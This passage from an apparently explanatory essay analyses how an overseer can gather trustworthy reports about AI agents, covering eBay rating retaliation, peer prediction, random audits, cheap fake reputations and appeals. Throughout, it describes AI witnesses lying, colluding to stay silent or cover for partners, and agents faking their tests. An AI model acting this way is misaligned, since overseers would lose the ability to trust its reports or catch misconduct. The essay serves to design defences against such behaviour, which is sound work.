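Cairn's ratings are also less tied to evidence than they might seem. Raters choose the weight of their own ratings, so a slanderer can claim to have used an agent it has never met. When Cairn summarises an agent's reputation, it checks that the ratings it cites exist, but not that they are true. Warnings can be hard to find. When Chard and colleagues searched a collection of tools and data sources by task, the item an agent had used appeared in the top five results 72% of the time, but only 34% of the time if its ratings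 were mostly negative. C should therefore look B up by name rather than assume B is safe because a search turned up no complaints.

### Collecting reports before showing them

eBay published each rating immediately, so a seller could read a buyer's complaint and retaliate, which gave buyers a reason to keep quiet about bad sellers. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2013) showed that traders tended to answer praise with praise and complaints with complaints, which distorted reputations and hampered trade.

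Bolton and colleagues analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a rating that was negative, neutral or later withdrawn, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a complaint with a negative rating typically did so within a day. Fewer than 2% of buyers' ratings in the American and German samples were negative, neutral or withdrawn, although another study estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions.

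Bolton and colleagues compared remedies by having 192 students trade in auctions for 60 rounds. After the auction set a price, the seller chose the quality of the goods. In the open version, each side could see the other's rating and respond to it. In the blind version, neither saw the other's rating before giving its own. The third version kept the open ratings and let buyers add a detailed rating that sellers couldn't answer.

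| | Open | Blind | Open plus one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| Sellers who left a rating | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Increase in gains from trade | – | 16% | 27% |

Both remedies made a good score more informative, but only the one-sided ratings clearly increased the gains from trade. The 16% increase with blind ratings could easily be due to chance. Blind ratings also reduced participation, because traders could no longer exchange praise for praise.

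eBay introduced one-sided detailed ratings in 2007 and showed sellers only the averages. Some buyers then used them to hide complaints. Among those who gave the lowest detailed ratings, about 15% still left a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against only 0.4% of these buyers, compared with 47% of those who complained publicly as well.

An overseer can apply both ideas by asking agent A about agent B without showing B the answer or letting B rate A in return. If the overseer also questions other witnesses before any of them hears A's verdict, their reports can't start a cascade. The reports will still match if the witnesses agreed on a story beforehand.

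The overseer should read reports as they arrive and hide them only from other agents. If reports were hidden from the overseer too, a seller could delay a bad rating until the deadline by not submitting its own, and keep cheating in the meantime. Anonymity is also harder to provide for agents than for eBay's buyers. eBay waited for at least ten detailed ratings before showing an average, but an agent may have had only one partner, and would then know who had complained.

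### Witnesses built on different models

Sealing reports doesn't help if copies of one model all misread a log in the same way. Using different models helps less than their number suggests, since the three forecasting models discussed earlier were equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Chard and colleagues used a Gemma model to rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, then had Claude Sonnet re-rate 3,306 of the comments. The two models agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85 between their ratings. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity on Moltbook, so popularity is a poor substitute for a reputation based on the quality of an agent's posts. But nobody independently established which agents were trustworthy, so the two models could share the same mistakes.

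Disagreement between models may be more useful to an overseer than agreement. Gemma and Claude differed most on comments of middling quality. An overseer could send disagreements to a human and check a small random sample of the rest. This would require running a second model and sorting out disagreements that come from different standards.

### Paying witnesses to predict each other

An overseer that can't check the facts could pay witnesses whose reports match, but this penalizes honest reports of rare events. Suppose again that 1% of agents misbehave, and that witnesses flag 80% of those and 5% of the rest. When one witness sees signs of misconduct, there is only about a 15% chance that a second witness will flag the same agent, because the signs may be a false alarm. The first witness would therefore expect to earn more by denying what it saw.

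Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) propose a solution called peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Suppose that A and another agent, D, both worked with B:

1. A reports whether it saw misconduct.
2. The overseer uses A's report to calculate how likely D is to flag B. The forecast is 15.4% if A flags B and 5.2% if A clears B.
3. D reports, without having seen A's report.
4. A receives a score based on how likely the forecast made D's actual report.

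Under the logarithmic score, A gets the natural logarithm of that probability. If A saw misconduct and says so, it can expect

0.154 × ln 0.154 + 0.846 × ln 0.846 = −0.43.

If A denies it, the chance that D flags B is still 15.4%, but the overseer now uses the wrong forecast. A can expect

0.154 × ln 0.052 + 0.846 × ln 0.948 = −0.50.

A witness that saw nothing wrong also does better by reporting honestly, with an expected payment of −0.20 for saying so and −0.26 for a false accusation. The overseer can add the same constant to every payment to make them all positive.

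These differences are small, but the overseer can enlarge them by multiplying all the scores. If B's success is worth 1 to A, the multiplier has to be about 14 before A does better by reporting B. Miller and colleagues suggest the same adjustment to cover the effort of observing carefully.

A serious weakness of the scheme is that A has reason to be honest only if it expects D to be honest. If all witnesses agree to report nothing, each gets ln 0.948 = −0.05, compared with an average of −0.22 if everyone is honest. They therefore do better by agreeing to stay silent, which also doesn't require them to look.

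Miller and colleagues suggest having witnesses fund each other's payments, so that they can't all earn more by colluding. But they would still save effort by staying silent. The overseer can also make it harder for two agents to coordinate by waiting until all the reports are in before choosing at random whose report is used to score whose.

Peer prediction also requires the overseer to know roughly how often agents misbehave and how often witnesses make mistakes. If A has other information about how D will report, it may do better by lying. For example, if A and D run on the same model and A can tell that D will misread the log, A has an incentive to report the same misreading even if it knows the truth.

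More elaborate versions don't need the overseer to know these rates. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no such method can guarantee that honesty earns everyone the highest reward if it relies only on participants' reports. Students grading each other's essays, for example, could all grade by length, which they can see without reading the essays. Witnesses could similarly base their reports on the length of a log or the name of B's model.

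### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model estimates how likely each answer is, with and without seeing one of the others. A model scores well if its answer helps the expert predict the other models' answers. The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores, and nobody has to supply the right answers.

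Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters, and it regained most of its lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

In another test, Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with AI judges that assessed answers directly. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger than the expert. They suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the other answers, so misleading ones hurt its predictions more.

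But individual scores are noisy. An honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of expert and participant. The scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics, hardly at all in the humanities, and inversely in general knowledge. This difference matters for gossip because a witness can't reason out whether B ran its tests, as it could the answer to a maths problem, and has to have seen the log.

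Collusion remains a problem. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half the group. A smaller expert resisted deception better, but its results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately the best policy in a large and diverse enough pool, even if its members start with different beliefs. That supports using witnesses built on different models, but the proof covers only a participant that lies on its own.

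### Checking reports at random

An overseer that can check some facts has a simpler option. Suppose a lie is worth *g* to the witness if nobody audits it, and costs the witness *L* if somebody does. If the chance of an audit is *a*, the witness can expect to gain (1 − *a*)*g* − *aL* by lying. The lie doesn't pay if

*aL* > (1 − *a*)*g*.

| Chance of an audit | Penalty needed if the lie is worth 1 |
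|---|---|
| 1% | More than 99 |
| 5% | More than 19 |
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 20% | More than 4 |
| 50% | More than 1 |

This assumes an audit always exposes the lie. If an audit exposes it only half the time, auditing 10% of reports deters lying no more than auditing 5% with perfect accuracy. The overseer also has to audit some reports that B did nothing wrong, or witnesses can safely cover for their partners. In the example with 1,000 agents, auditing 10% of all reports means 100 inspections, while auditing 10% of accusations means about six.

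Gao and colleagues compare random checks with peer prediction. In their simple scheme, graders are rewarded for agreeing with a trusted evaluator when their work is checked, and receive a fixed reward when it isn't. Each grader then does best by grading honestly, whatever the others do, so graders gain nothing by colluding. Adding peer prediction to the checks increased the number of checks needed to make honesty the most rewarding outcome, for every method they examined that their result covers. They also report that a grading system based on random checks worked well over three years in a large class.

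Qiu and colleagues developed their peer prediction method for questions so hard that no reliable evaluator exists. An overseer can usually check whether B ran its tests by inspecting the logs or running the tests again, so audits are the better choice there. Peer prediction may be worth trying for judgements that nobody can check, such as whether B's research plan is any good.

Audits can deter honest witnesses from reporting if the overseer punishes every accusation that turns out to be wrong. In the example, 86% of honest flags point at innocent agents. With an audit rate of 10% and a penalty of 10, a witness would expect to lose 0.86 by honestly flagging someone. To offset that loss, the overseer would have to give a reward of about 62 for each accusation that an audit confirms. An agent making random accusations would still expect to lose, since only 1% of them would be right.

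An easier solution is to penalise witnesses for misreporting what they saw, not for being wrong about B. If the log looked suspicious, A should face no penalty for saying so. This works only if the overseer knows which log A opened, which is another reason to keep a record of access.

The penalty also has to matter to whoever controls the report. An AI agent may have no money to lose, so the overseer might have to charge its owner or stop giving it work. Some models in the gossip experiments responded closely to incentives, but others hardly did, so a penalty may not make every agent more honest.

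### Making a name worth keeping

Penalties don't work if an owner can replace a name that has a bad reputation with a new one. On ERC-8004, creating and rating agents is so cheap that fake reviewers appear to outnumber genuine ones.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
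| Rated agents left without a valid rating once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

An owner can get around the registry's rule against rating one's own agent by using another account. If replacing a name costs 5.5 cents and the overseer audits 10% of reports, the threat of losing the name deters only lies worth less than about 0.6 cents.

A deposit raises the penalty. With the same audit rate, an overseer would need a deposit of more than $90 to deter a lie worth $10. Honest owners would get it back, but small developers might be unable to afford one for every agent. The overseer could instead verify who owns each agent and count all of an owner's agents as one witness. That would stop B's owner from recommending B twenty times, but two owners could still agree to praise each other's agents.

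Ignoring unverified reviewers may also discourage them from reporting. On eBay's Chinese site, ratings by buyers who hadn't proved their identity didn't count towards a seller's reputation. These buyers rated 3% of their transactions, while verified buyers rated 15%. Bolton and colleagues caution that unverified buyers may have been less experienced or less committed to the site, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

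### Trusting witnesses that have been right before

An overseer can also give more weight to witnesses that have rarely flagged honest agents. The weight should not depend on the share of a witness's accusations that prove correct, because that share is low even for a careful witness when misconduct is rare.

Measuring this error rate takes many checks. If a witness is tested on 60 agents that the overseer knows to be honest and clears them all, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the witness wrongly flags fewer than 5% of honest agents. New witnesses have no such record, and a model that recognises the test may be more careful than usual. Measuring accuracy by how often a witness agrees with the others would be easier, but it would reward copying and penalise the only witness to a real offence.

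A good record also makes a witness's lies more valuable, because others are more likely to believe them. An overseer should therefore limit how much weight any one witness's reports can carry, and audit more often when more is at stake. With a penalty of 9, auditing 10% of reports is just enough to deter a lie worth 1, but deterring a lie worth 9 requires auditing half of them. The record should cover only a witness's reports, since B might do excellent work for its clients and still lie about a competitor.

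### Expiry and appeal

Letting reports fade helps a wrongly accused agent recover its reputation, but it also makes good reputations easier to damage. Under Cairn's formula, an agent that gets one perfect rating a day never scores above 0.72, because its earlier ratings keep fading. Ten false ratings of 0 on the same day would lower its score to 0.37. If ratings didn't fade, an agent with 100 perfect ones would still score 0.89 after the same attack.

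A three-day half-life makes sense for reports about a data service that may break tomorrow, but is probably too short for reports of misconduct. If B faked its tests, it could wait a week or two and look almost like a newcomer. By comparison, eBay kept detailed ratings for 12 months. An overseer could let complaints about speed fade within days and keep confirmed cases of cheating for much longer.

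An appeal can correct a false accusation sooner. On ERC-8004, anyone can reply to a rating, and reviewers can revoke their own ratings, which stay visible but are marked as revoked. But a reply helps only if C reads it, and if A lied, it has no reason to revoke its rating. So an overseer that hears appeals should be able to remove an accusation from B's score without A's consent.

Requiring the accuser's consent to withdraw a report can encourage retaliation. eBay let buyers and sellers withdraw their ratings by mutual agreement, and Bolton and colleagues point out that a seller who answered a complaint with a negative rating was more likely to get the buyer to agree to a withdrawal. If B could bargain with A in the same way, B would have a reason to accuse A in return. The overseer should decide the appeal from the logs, and keep the logs after the score has faded in case the same accusation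 comes up again.
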